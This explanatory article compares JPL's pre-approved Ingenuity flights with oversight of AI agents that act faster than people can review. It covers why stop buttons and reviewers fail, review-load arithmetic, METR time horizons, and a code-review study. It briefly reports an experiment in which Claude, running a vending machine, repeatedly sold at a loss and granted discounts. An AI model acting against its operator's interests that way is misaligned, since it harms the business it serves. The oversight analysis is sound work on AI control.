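# Ingenuity's pre-approved flight plans as a model for overseeing AI agents that cannot be interrupted in time

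## Ingenuity, AI agents and what is being compared

Ingenuity was a small robotic helicopter that NASA flew on Mars between April 2021 and January 2024. It was the first aircraft to make a powered, controlled flight on another planet. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built and operated it. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody could steer the helicopter in flight. JPL engineers planned each flight beforehand, sent the instructions, and learned hours later how it had gone.

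People who supervise AI agents have a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking a series of actions through software tools, with little or no human input between them. The problem comes from speed rather than distance. An agent can act faster than a person can check what it has done, so the person may have to give permission first and check afterwards, as JPL's engineers did for nearly three years.

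### The helicopter

Ingenuity weighed 1.8 kilograms and stood about half a metre tall. Its body, roughly the size of a tissue box, held computers, batteries, heaters and a radio. Two rotors above the body, each 1.2 metres across, turned in opposite directions at about 2,400 revolutions per minute. They had to be large and fast because the air on Mars is only about 1% as dense as Earth's, although the weaker gravity, a little over a third of Earth's, helped somewhat. A solar panel on top charged the batteries. One camera pointed down for navigation and another took colour pictures of the terrain. The helicopter carried no scientific instruments. NASA's *Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Landing Press Kit* (2021) describes the project as a technology demonstration, NASA's term for a first test of a new capability, with limited scope.

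It was also cheap by the standards of planetary exploration. NASA put the total at about $85 million. According to The Planetary Society's *Ingenuity, NASA's Mars Helicopter*, building it cost $80 million and operating it for the month that NASA expected it to fly cost $5 million, while the mission that carried it to Mars cost $2.7 billion.

That mission centred on Perseverance, a rover the size of a small SUV with its own scientific programme. Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater on 18 February 2021 with the helicopter folded under its belly. In early April the rover lowered Ingenuity to the ground and drove off so sunlight could reach the helicopter's solar panel. From then on Ingenuity kept itself charged and warm, but it still needed the rover for radio contact with Earth.

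The plan allowed for up to five flights within 30 sols (Martian days of about 24 hours and 40 minutes). No flight was to last much more than 90 seconds or rise above five metres. On the first flight, on 19 April, the helicopter climbed to three metres, hovered for 30 seconds and descended, taking 39.1 seconds in total. After the fifth, NASA kept it in service as a scout for the rover's drivers and scientists. It flew until 18 January 2024, when a rough landing damaged its rotor blades.

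By then it had made 72 flights, covered 17 kilometres and spent 128.8 minutes in the air, according to NASA's *Ingenuity Mars Helicopter*. JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA's Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024) adds that it used 48 different airfields over almost 1,000 sols. On average, it flew for about 107 seconds roughly once every two weeks. Its operators therefore spent nearly all of the mission preparing the next flight or studying the last one, and very little of it waiting for a flight to end. The grounded helicopter's computer and sensors kept working for a while. JPL's *Mars Helicopter Team Witnesses Final Downlink* (2024) records that on 16 April 2024 its engineers received one last transmission, which confirmed that new software would let it go on collecting data where it stood.

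### One command out, one record back

A command for Ingenuity started as a file at JPL. *Ingenuity Mars Helicopter* (Balaram, 2021), a set of slides by the project's chief engineer, diagrams one day of communications. During the Martian night, the helicopter team wrote its commands and delivered them to the team that ran Perseverance. The commands then travelled to Mars with the rover's.

Pegah Pashai, a systems engineer at JPL, explains in NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language* how the commands were sent. At the end of every shift, the rover's engineers prepared and reviewed a "Radsheet" (radiation sheet), which set the exact time each group of commands would leave Earth. They had to reserve time on an antenna of the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of giant dishes in California, Spain and Australia. The dish had to be facing Mars when the rover powered up and turned its own antenna towards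 Earth, and the schedule had to allow for the signal's travel time. The shift ended when the engineers handed the Radsheet to the mission controller, known as the Ace.

The signal reached Perseverance directly or through a spacecraft orbiting Mars. The rover's main computer passed the helicopter's share to the Helicopter Base Station, an electronics box on the rover, which transmitted it to Ingenuity over a radio link with a range of about a kilometre. The helicopter then had its flight plan, the sequence of commands and waypoints for its next flight. A waypoint is a position the helicopter must reach, with a heading and a waiting time. In Balaram's diagram, the helicopter did the rest of the day's work without anyone's help. It set its alarms, switched on the flight computer when the time came, flew, stored the data, sent off the files and went back to sleep.

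Ingenuity sent back telemetry, the measurements and images that a machine sends about its own state and surroundings. During a flight, it streamed data to the base station, which stored it. After landing, the helicopter sent the same data again, along with further data from the flight. The rover could send small amounts straight to Earth. Large files would have taken too long that way, so the rover sent most of them to a passing orbiter, which forwarded them to the dishes on Earth, as JPL's *The Mars Relay Network Connects Us to NASA's Martian Explorers* (2021) describes.

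Light time is the time a radio signal takes to travel one way between two places. Between Earth and Mars it ranges from 3 to 22 minutes, according to Pashai, as the two planets move around the Sun. It was 11 minutes and 22 seconds on the day Perseverance landed and 15 minutes and 27 seconds on the day of Ingenuity's first flight, two months later. About every 26 months the Sun comes between the planets and the link fails altogether. McBrayer, Chai and Judd estimated in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* that such an outage lasts about 12 days on average, assuming that signals fail whenever Mars appears within two degrees of the Sun.

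Ingenuity took off at 3:34 a.m. Eastern time on 19 April 2021, and the data confirming the flight reached JPL at 6:46 a.m., according to JPL's *NASA's Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Succeeds in Historic First Flight* (2021). The signal's trip from Mars took only about 15 minutes of that time. Most of the remaining three hours presumably went on storing the files and waiting for the next relay. Because of the delay, Ingenuity was "on its own during the entirety of the flight" once the commands had gone, as Håvard Grip, the helicopter's chief pilot, put it in NASA's podcast *Small Steps, Giant Leaps* (2022).

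### What an AI agent does

A chatbot in its simplest form takes text and returns text. An agent uses the same kind of model, but other software carries out what the model writes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on such systems, describes the basic loop, in which the model infers a next step, calls a tool, receives the result, and uses it to work out the following step.

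Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges the wrong postage on orders of two items. The model receives the request and a list of tools for searching the shop's files, opening a file, changing one, and running the tests that check whether the program works. It first calls the search tool with the word "postage". The surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The model then calls other tools to open one of the files it found, change a line and run the tests. Two tests fail, the software adds the error messages to the text, and the model changes another line. The loop continues until the model writes a closing message instead of calling another tool, or until the software stops it at a limit on time or money. A run like this may take dozens of steps, and the programmer may be away for all of them.

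Zhu and Cai divide such a system into parts that people often treat as one. The model produces the text. The software around it, which they call the harness, supplies the tools, keeps the memory, handles the passwords and enforces the limits. The environment is whatever the actions change, in this case the shop's code. The last part is the person or institution that sets the objective and grants the authority to pursue it. The model's capability does not determine how much authority the agent has, which can range from none to full access. The harness also includes approval steps and monitoring, so two products built on the same model can give their users very different amounts of control.

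### What it means to oversee one

Overseeing a machine means approving what it is about to do, watching it work, stopping it when something goes wrong, and correcting the machine or the damage. A programmer can in principle do all of this with a coding agent by setting it to ask before it changes a file, following each step on the screen, pressing a stop button, and restoring the old version of the code afterwards. It is less clear that a person will manage any of this in time to matter, and Zhu and Cai warn against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

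Nobody on Earth could watch an Ingenuity flight as it happened or stop one. The team could approve a flight plan before sending it, and could correct problems later with a different plan or new software. Grip, who had led the development of the flight control system, wrote in Smithsonian magazine's *The First Martian Pilot Tells What It's Like to Fly* that a Martian pilot's fine adjustments of the controls are "something you did in the past", in code written years before the flight.

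Some of Ingenuity's builders disagreed about whether all this made it "autonomous." Inside Unmanned Systems' *JPL*, an article on the navigation system, put the question to engineers at AeroVironment, the company that made the rotors. Matt Keennon answered that the helicopter could not fly for half a second without making decisions based on its motion sensors. Ben Pipenberg objected that it made no navigation decisions and simply followed a path that people had uploaded from Earth. Both were right about the helicopter, but they were talking about different things. People also call AI agents autonomous, and they usually mean much more than keeping to a path. The programmer in the example, for instance, named a fault and left the agent to find the files.

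### The comparison

The two cases may share a pattern of supervision. People approve a bounded stretch of action in advance, the machine carries it out alone, and people review the result before they approve any more. Each approval covers everything the machine does between one review and the next. NASA planned Ingenuity's test flights this way, in blocks of three sols. On the first sol, the team sent the commands, the helicopter flew, and the team took a first look at the data. The full engineering data arrived on the second sol and the images on the third, and that evening the team met to decide whether to fly again and what to attempt. For the coding agent, a stretch might be an afternoon's work on a separate copy of the shop's code, which the programmer reads through before any customer uses it. Few if any published works compare the two cases at length. The helicopter's engineers were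 solving a problem about Mars, and the parallel with AI agents is an inference from what they did.

Several features of Ingenuity's flights might explain why this kind of supervision worked for so long. The flights were short, and people had planned each manoeuvre. Engineers had already flown the design in a vacuum chamber at JPL, in air as thin as that of Mars. A mistake could also damage very little near the flight path besides the helicopter itself. Which of these features did the supervision depend on, and how many of them does an AI agent share when working in a company's files?

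## When a person cannot step in fast enough

A programmer with a stop button may be as unable to stop an AI agent in time as JPL was to stop a flight, though usually for different reasons. Interrupting a machine means changing or ending what it is doing in time to prevent harm. This requires that information about the machine reach someone who is paying attention, that the person respond quickly enough, and that the machine carry out the person's command.

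Interruption can therefore fail in four ways: the signal arrives too late, the person reacts too slowly, nobody is watching, or the stop command does not work. These failures need different remedies. For example, hiring a second operator can help ensure that someone is watching, but it does not reduce the time a signal takes to reach Mars.

### The four failures on Mars and in software

Distance made every signal from Ingenuity late. An agent's signals usually cross a computer network in a fraction of a second, but they can still come too late if the harness shows each command only after carrying it out. If the coding agent that was looking for the postage fault deletes a folder by mistake, the folder is gone by the time the programmer reads the command in the log. The agent's own information can also be late. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of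 agents that operate ordinary software, point out that windows change and permission prompts appear while an agent is working. A short delay can make a correct check out of date before the agent acts on it.

A person may see a command before it runs and still be too slow to stop it. Ingenuity needed corrections within a few hundredths of a second, and software actions can be just as quick. Chen and colleagues warn that one mistake can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer. Any of these can be complete before anyone finishes reading the command. Chen and colleagues also note that one typed command can replace many mouse clicks and is often easier to inspect later, but a single wrong command can do more damage than a wrong click. Stopping the agent afterwards therefore prevents less of the harm.

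JPL's engineers were always waiting for a flight's data, and the helicopter stayed on the ground until they had looked at it. But people often use AI agents so that nobody has to watch. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI Act, recounts an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Over a month, Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and lost money. Preventing this did not take quick reflexes, but someone had to notice a pattern in a series of small sales.

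The stop command can also fail. Even if one had reached Ingenuity in mid-air, switching off the motors would have made the helicopter fall, so the only safe way to stop was to land. For an agent, a stop button normally ends the loop in which the harness calls the model. It does not recall an email that the agent has sent, and it may not end a job that the agent has already started on another computer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists distributed systems and human dependence among the reasons a simple "off switch" may not be enough. The paper's argument is conceptual and concerns global catastrophes, but a stop button can also fall short in ordinary work when a task runs in more than one place.

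### Three delays on Mars

Ingenuity's operators faced three delays of very different lengths. The shortest was in the helicopter's own control loop. Like almost all helicopters, Ingenuity was unstable. If its controls had been held fixed, a small disturbance would have grown until the helicopter crashed, so its flight computer adjusted them 500 times a second. *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter* explains that Ingenuity's small size made its motion fast, so the designers had to keep delays in the loop to a minimum.

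Two quantities determine how much delay such a loop can tolerate. The crossover frequency is roughly the fastest wobble that the controller can still correct effectively. Grip and colleagues put it at 2.5 to 3 hertz (cycles per second) for the innermost loop. The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop can bear at that frequency before its corrections come so late that they enlarge the wobble. Engineers measure it in degrees, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. A delay uses up 360 degrees × frequency × delay in seconds, so the longest tolerable delay is:

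longest delay = phase margin / (360 × crossover frequency)

With a phase margin of 45 degrees, a common target in control engineering, the delay limit at 2.5 hertz is 45 / (360 × 2.5), or 0.05 seconds. At 3 hertz, it falls to about 0.04 seconds. A generous margin of 60 degrees would raise the limit at 2.5 hertz only to about 0.07 seconds.

People take about 0.2 seconds to react to something they see, so a pilot standing beside the helicopter and correcting every tilt by hand would have been about four times too slow. If the helicopter had been as far away as the Moon, a signal's round trip would have taken about 2.6 seconds, about 50 times too long. Even delays of a few thousandths of a second between two onboard computers concerned JPL's engineers, so they had the flight computer use its latest motion readings to update each position estimate before acting on it.

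This calculation applies only to keeping the helicopter stable. A distant person could in principle make slower decisions, such as calling off a flight towards a bad landing site. At 2 metres per second, the top speed planned for the test flights, Ingenuity would have moved about 5 metres in the time a signal takes to travel to the Moon and back. Mars was too far away even for those slower decisions. On the day of the first flight, which lasted 39.1 seconds, a signal took about 15 minutes to reach Earth, and a command sent in reply would have taken another 15. Even the longest later flight lasted only 169.5 seconds, just under the three minutes a signal needs to travel one way when the planets are closest.

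Planning and relay took far longer than either the flight or the signal's round trip. Ingenuity made its first three flights on sols 58, 61 and 64 of the rover's mission, about 74 hours apart. That gap is some 6,800 times the length of the first flight, and a signal's round trip accounts for less than 1% of it. Even with an instantaneous radio link, the engineers would have needed nearly as long to collect the files, study them and agree on a plan.

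JPL dealt with each delay differently. Onboard software ran the control loop, JPL approved flights in advance to account for the signal delay between Earth and Mars, and the helicopter waited on the ground during the days of planning.

### Moving and waiting

Engineers had studied control at a distance long before Ingenuity. In the 1960s William Ferrell, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, inserted an artificial delay into a remote manipulator, a device with which an operator moves a distant mechanical hand. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators hit on the same strategy by themselves, which he called "move-and-wait". They made a movement without seeing its effect, stopped until the delayed result appeared, and then made the next one. Ferrell could accurately predict how long a task would take from measurements made without any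 delay. In simplified form:

time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × length of each wait

A task with ten waits for a reply from Earth would take an extra 26 seconds at the Moon's distance and an extra five hours at Mars's distance during Ingenuity's first flight.

Other researchers looked for ways to keep steering despite a delay. In *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966) tested a predictor as a driving aid. Thirty people steered a vehicle along a course at 2 to 5 miles per hour while their commands took effect 2.6 seconds late. At the highest speed, the vehicle would have covered nearly six metres before responding. Such an aid has to predict further ahead as the delay grows.

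Move-and-wait also needs a machine that can wait. A mechanical hand can hold still and a vehicle can park, but a helicopter in the air has to keep correcting itself. Ingenuity could wait only on the ground, so each flight was in effect one move, and the days between flights were the wait. These moves were far larger than Ferrell's, and the helicopter had to correct its own errors in flight.

Thomas Sheridan, who had supervised Ferrell's doctoral thesis (1964), became the best-known theorist of this arrangement, called supervisory control. A person sets goals and checks results, while a remote machine runs the fast control loops itself, which requires some intelligence on board. Ingenuity and the coding agent both fit this description well, although the agent also chooses its own steps.

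An agent can usually pause between steps at little risk, because the files don't change while a person reads. The difficulty is finding enough people to read.

### How quickly reviewers fall behind

A simple formula gives the amount of work that agents create for the people who check them:

load per reviewer = actions per hour × hours per review / number of reviewers

A load of 1 means each reviewer is busy every minute. When the load is above 1, the backlog grows for as long as the agents keep working.

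Suppose ten agents each make 120 tool calls an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review one. Each hour's 1,200 calls would take ten hours to review, so keeping up would require ten people working without breaks. A single reviewer would get through 120 calls in the first hour and leave 1,080 unread. If that person reviewed the calls in order, they would reach the last of these nine hours after the agent made it. Even with the agents in the next room, the backlog would delay the reviewer far longer than light time delayed JPL, and the delay would keep growing as long as the agents worked at this rate.

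The harness could instead hold every call until someone approves it. A person would then see every call before it ran, but one reviewer could approve only 120 calls an hour, so the ten agents together would work no faster than one does now. Whether that slowdown is acceptable depends on what the agents are doing.

Ten reviewers is also a minimum, because calls do not arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and calls arriving at random, the average wait is the review time × load / (1 − load), where load is the share of time the reviewer is busy. At a load of 0.8, a call waits two minutes before its 30-second review begins. At 0.95, it waits nine and a half minutes. A reviewer who has to catch mistakes quickly needs a lot of idle time, which employers may be reluctant to pay for.

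The 30-second review time is an assumption. A person can approve a search of the shop's files at a glance but may need several minutes to check a change to its payment records. If one call in twenty needs a person, and each review takes two minutes, the ten agents need two reviewers instead of ten. This saving depends on sorting the calls correctly, because nobody reads the other nineteen.

### What time horizons measure

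METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a "time horizon" for leading models, a widely quoted measure that can be mistaken for how long agents can run unattended. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

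These hours measure skilled human work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the task took people, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A 27-hour horizon therefore means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. The agent typically works several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. At five times human speed, it would finish a 27-hour task in under five and a half hours.

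So the horizon gives some indication of how much work can pile up between two reviews, but it doesn't show how long an agent can safely be left alone. A success rate of one half is far too low for that, and failures are hard to foresee. METR gives the example of an agent based on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person who delegates a task of that length cannot tell from the length alone which group it belongs to.

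In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) adds that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are damaging or hard to detect. It also warns that a longer horizon may not reduce human work in proportion. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take longer. In the load formula, the increase in time per review may partly offset the drop in the number of reviews.

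The hours are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's estimates to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, putting the November figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The tasks also favour work that a computer can mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Agents most need a human reviewer for work of this kind, because no automatic check can take the person's place.

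### A company whose reviewers fell behind

Software companies offer some evidence of what happens when AI speeds up work and the number of reviewers does not keep pace. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a medium-sized company. In June 2025, its technology chief set a public target for engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the program.

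The company gave the researchers its records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, along with logs of who had used AI tools and when. Developers had started using AI at different times. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months to account for company-wide trends. They estimated that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold at the level of use reached in April 2026. Total output per active developer rose more, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, but the researchers could not tell how much of the additional rise came from AI.

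Human review did not keep up as the company's monthly volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The changes also got longer, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

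Together, the shares and the growth in volume suggest that the number of pull requests with a human review more than doubled, while the number without one grew about ninefold. These trends come from a single company, and they do not prove that AI was the cause. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit its spending on it, so reviewers elsewhere may have fallen behind more slowly.

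Reviewers of pull requests check finished work, so a late review delays the code rather than letting a running agent do more harm. The study is therefore evidence about how far human attention stretches, and only indirectly about interruption. The thinner review also caused no obvious damage. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by fixes than by new features. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, and also miss code that becomes harder to maintain, so they found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out a gradual one.

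## What people decided before a flight and what the software decided during it

Unlike the reviewers in He and colleagues' study, who read code that already existed, JPL's engineers had to judge a flight before it took place. Advance approval covers everything that happens during the approved period. For Ingenuity, that meant a route that people had set out metre by metre and tens of thousands of small corrections to the rotor blades that nobody could list beforehand. The engineers could check the route, but for the corrections they had to rely on software they had written and tested before the helicopter left Earth.

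### Planning a flight

Every flight plan needed a landing site, and Ingenuity at first could not tell safe ground from dangerous ground. Grip told Aviation Today (2021) that the search for the first airfield began within hours of Perseverance's landing. The search took weeks, and the team mapped even tiny rocks, Grip recalled in Science News' *Here's how NASA's Ingenuity helicopter has spent 1 year on Mars*.

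Tim Canham, who led the helicopter's operations, explained to IEEE Spectrum (2021) shortly before the rover's landing how the team would choose an airfield. They would narrow down the candidate sites using pictures from orbit, then use the rover to survey one closely for rocks, slope and texture. Texture mattered because the helicopter navigated by following visible features on the ground. Bare, smooth ground is the safest to land on but the worst to navigate over, so the team wanted plenty of small rocks and no big ones. Grip and colleagues specified that the early flights would start and finish within an inspected area of 10 by 10 metres.

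The team also chose the time of day. Project manager MiMi Aung said it picked 12:30 p.m. local Mars time for the first flight after weighing the expected wind against the energy in the batteries (Rev, *NASA Press Conference Transcript on Mars Helicopter Ingenuity April 9*, 2021). Asked whether the rover's weather station would allow or deny a flight in strong wind, Canham replied that the station sent its data to Earth, where a separate team decoded them, so people apparently made the decision. The afternoon before Flight 19 was due, the team learned of a dust storm and postponed the flight, Grip told Science News.

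People chose the rotor speed before a flight according to the air density, and the software held the rotors at that speed throughout. When the air thinned in the Martian summer, the team raised the speed from 2,537 to 2,700 revolutions per minute. The faster rotors heated the motors more quickly, which limited flights to about 130 seconds.

Ben Morrell, an operations engineer at JPL, gives an unusually full account of one decision in NASA's *Balancing Risks in the ‘Séítah’ Region*. In spring 2022 the helicopter had to leave an area of dunes and boulders called Séítah and stay ahead of the rover. The team considered three plans:

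- A single long flight would have needed 170 seconds in the air. The motors would have overheated unless the team waited for cooler weather, and the rover was moving on.
- Two flights of about 130 seconds each would have needed no new settings. The first would have landed among the dunes, however, and the route crossed the predicted positions of debris from Perseverance's landing, which could have confused the helicopter's sensors.
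- A short hop could test the lower rotor speed and a takeoff half an hour earlier in the morning, when the air was cooler. If both worked, the next flight could last 160 seconds and clear the area in one go. The batteries would hold less charge at that hour, so the team would first have to wake the helicopter at the new time without flying it.

Errors in the helicopter's estimate of its position grew as it flew, particularly over rough ground, so a longer flight needed a larger area of safe ground to land on. JPL's engineers drew this area on a map as an ellipse. The short hop could end inside the large ellipse they had already checked for the previous flight.

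The team chose the hop, Flight 24, which lasted 69.5 seconds and covered 47 metres. Morrell writes that no option was best on every count and that the team relied on the available data and its members' judgement. He credits the decision to the helicopter team as a whole and mentions no senior official who had to sign it. The people who worked out the alternatives seem to have also approved the flight.

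After the site, time and rotor speed were settled, the engineers planned the route in simulation as a series of waypoints and then wrote a file of commands. Grip, who also flew light aircraft, said in AOPA's *Håvard Fjær Grip* that his pilot's training had taught him to use checklists and performance tables for this work.

The file had no effect until the helicopter received it. Before Flight 50, the team tried sol after sol to send the instructions but could not make contact. According to NASA, Ingenuity was losing power on some nights, which made its waking time hard to predict. Under NASA's plan for the first flight, the helicopter would bring its rotors up to full speed and take off only if it passed its final self-checks. The software could thus cancel a flight that people had approved, but it could not substitute a different flight.

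### The plan for Flight 6

Flight 6, on 22 May 2021, was the first after the five test flights. A few days beforehand, NASA published the route in NASA's *Plans Underway for Ingenuity’s Sixth Flight*, and Grip later gave the commanded distances in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. The helicopter was to:

1. climb to 10 metres;
2. fly 150 metres southwest at 4 metres per second;
3. fly 15 metres south while taking pictures towards the west;
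4. fly 50 metres northeast and land.

These legs total 215 metres over the ground, but the helicopter would land at a new airfield only about 111 metres from where it started. Before Flight 5, it had scouted the landing site from the air on an earlier flight. For Flight 6, the team relied on pictures from HiRISE, a camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. The pictures suggested that the ground was fairly flat and had few obstacles.

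According to Grip and colleagues, each waypoint specified a position, a heading to hold on the way there, another to turn to on arrival, and a time to wait. The heading did not have to match the direction of travel. On the southward leg the helicopter presumably faced west and moved sideways, because its colour camera pointed forwards.

NASA expected the flight to last about 140 seconds. Flying the 215 metres at 4 metres per second would take about 54 seconds. Climbing and descending at 1 metre per second, the rate for the test flights, would add 20 seconds. Turns, stops, changes of speed and perhaps a slower pass for the pictures would take up the remaining 66 seconds or so. Each turn on the spot took several seconds, so people had to allow time for every turn when they planned how far the helicopter could go.

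No part of the route depended on what the helicopter found. Ingenuity was meant to photograph sand ripples and outcrops of bright rock. If the best examples had been 20 metres further on, it would still have photographed the planned location and continued to the next waypoint. A fault in the stream of navigation images disrupted the later part of the flight, but the helicopter landed within about 5 metres of the intended spot.

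### What the software did in the air

To carry out a plan like this one, the flight software went through twelve modes in a fixed order. In each mode it did one job until a set condition ended it. On the ground, it measured the helicopter's tilt, started the navigation software and spun up the rotors. The main modes after that were these, as Grip describes them with his colleagues and in NASA's *What We’re Learning About Ingenuity’s Flight Control and Aerodynamic Performance*:

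| Mode | What the helicopter did | What ended the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Pushed off with thrust about 20% greater than its weight | A height of 5 centimetres, or 0.4 seconds |
| Climb | Rose at 1 metre per second | The planned flight height |
| Waypoint tracking | Flew the route | Completion of the last waypoint |
| Descent | Sank at 1 metre per second while holding its position | An estimated height of half a metre |
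| Landing | Kept sinking and checked for contact with the ground | A sudden drop of 25 centimetres per second in its rate of descent |
| Touchdown | Set the blades to produce almost no lift | A wait of three seconds |

Waypoint tracking also followed a fixed order. The helicopter adjusted its height, turned to the heading for the leg, flew in a straight line, stopped, turned to its next heading and waited. It then repeated these steps for the next waypoint. Each mode could lead only to the one after it, except when a serious fault led to an emergency landing.

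JPL kept this design for a larger helicopter meant to collect rock samples, a project NASA dropped in 2024. *Mars Sample Recovery Helicopter Aerial Mode Commander Design Using Executable Models* (Jones-Wilson, Karagoz and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a sequence is less complex than its number of modes suggests, because one mode necessarily leads to the next. The fixed order also makes the sequence easier to approve, since an engineer who knew the waypoints could write down beforehand everything Ingenuity would do, in order. A programmer cannot do that for the coding agent, because it picks each tool call after seeing the result of the last.

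The software did have to work out where the helicopter was. Mars has no satellite navigation and no magnetic field strong enough for a compass, so Ingenuity started with an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. The software added up these measurements to estimate how far the helicopter had moved and which way it was tilting. Small errors also added up, so the estimate got steadily worse.

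The software used a laser and a camera to help correct its estimate of the helicopter's motion. The laser measured the distance to the ground 50 times a second. The camera took 30 pictures a second, and the software picked out high-contrast features in them, such as the edges of rocks. It predicted where each feature should appear if its estimate was right, compared the prediction with the picture, and used the difference to correct the estimate.

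For a feature directly below a level helicopter, the geometry is roughly:

speed = height × shift in angle between pictures × pictures per second

The angle is in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). At the 4 metres per second planned for Flight 6, the helicopter would move about 13 centimetres between pictures. From 10 metres up, a rock below it would shift by about 0.0133 radians, or three quarters of a degree. Multiplying the height by this angle and by the 30 pictures taken each second (10 × 0.0133 × 30) gives back the speed. A slow flight near the ground can produce the same shift as a fast one higher up, so the software also needs the height from the laser. If the laser had wrongly given 11 metres, the same shift would have implied 4.4 metres per second.

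Ingenuity's software compared each picture with a reference picture from slightly earlier and combined the result with the inertial measurements, giving more weight to whichever was more reliable at the time. It also assumed that the ground was flat, which could be wrong over rough terrain. Below a height of about one metre, it used only the inertial sensor, in case dust blown up by the rotors interfered with the laser and camera.

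The method tracked the helicopter's motion but provided no fixed landmarks, so errors in horizontal position and heading could grow throughout a flight. To correct them, people on Earth compared a picture the helicopter saved just before touchdown with terrain they already knew. Grip said in NASA's podcast that Ingenuity did not know where it was when it woke up in the morning. People had to work out its location before planning the next flight.

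To steer, the software calculated where the helicopter should be at each moment, compared that with its estimate of the helicopter's motion, and corrected the difference by changing the angle of the blades. Tilting every blade by the same amount changed the lift, while tilting each blade more on one side of its turn than on the other made the helicopter lean and move sideways. The software updated these settings 500 times a second, or about twelve times in each turn of the rotors. At that rate, it would make about 70,000 updates in the 140 seconds planned for Flight 6, and nobody reviewed any of them beforehand.

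Ingenuity hovered accurately on its early flights, keeping its height to within about a centimetre and its heading to within 1.5 degrees. It drifted sideways by up to 25 centimetres, which Grip attributed to gusts. He said these figures came mostly from the helicopter's own estimates, because JPL had little independent evidence of its position.

These updates were the adjustments that Grip, in Smithsonian magazine, said he had already made when he wrote the code. The team chose a route for each flight it approved but usually reused the same code. The value of each approval therefore depended on how well the engineers had tested that code.

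### The tests behind an approval

JPL began testing in 2014, in a vacuum chamber filled with thin carbon dioxide to imitate the air of Mars. An experienced pilot flew a small prototype by remote control. It hopped twice and broke apart. The engineer in charge of the chamber tests said at the briefing that Rev transcribed that the test showed rotors could lift a helicopter in such thin air, but that things happened too fast for a human pilot to react.

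A prototype with its own control system flew in the chamber in 2016, a complete engineering model in 2018 and Ingenuity in 2019. Because gravity on Mars is 38% of Earth's, a cord from the ceiling carried about 62% of the complete helicopter's weight. The cord also pulled the helicopter back towards the middle when it moved sideways, so the engineers limited sideways movement to half a metre. Aung confirmed to KCRW that the helicopter had flown no farther sideways than this before it reached Mars, where the first leg of Flight 6 was 300 times as long.

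Engineers also mounted Ingenuity's sensors and computers on an ordinary drone, flew it outdoors, in one case 90 metres out and back, and compared the estimated route with accurate positions from satellite navigation. To test the controls in wind, they built a wall of about 900 small fans inside the chamber. But no place on Earth had thin air, realistic ground, low gravity and room to fly all at once, so Grip and colleagues combined these conditions in a computer simulation and adjusted parts of the model to fit measurements from the chamber.

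They used a Monte Carlo method, which means running the same calculation many times with randomly chosen conditions. Their paper reports a set of 247 complete flights, each with a short sideways movement. The conditions that varied included:

- the density of the air and the wind;
- the shape and texture of the ground, and how it behaved under the landing legs;
- the performance of the motors and of the devices that set the blade angles;
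- errors in the sensors, such as a slightly misaligned camera or blurred pictures;
- the stiffness of the landing gear's dampers, and delays in the navigation computer.

The engineers then checked each landing against four limits. The helicopter had to touch down at no more than 2 metres per second vertically and 0.5 metres per second horizontally, tilted no more than 15 degrees and rotating no faster than 40 degrees per second. Beyond these limits the landing gear might not have kept it upright. All 247 landings stayed well within them, even though most of the conditions covered a wider range than the team expected on Mars.

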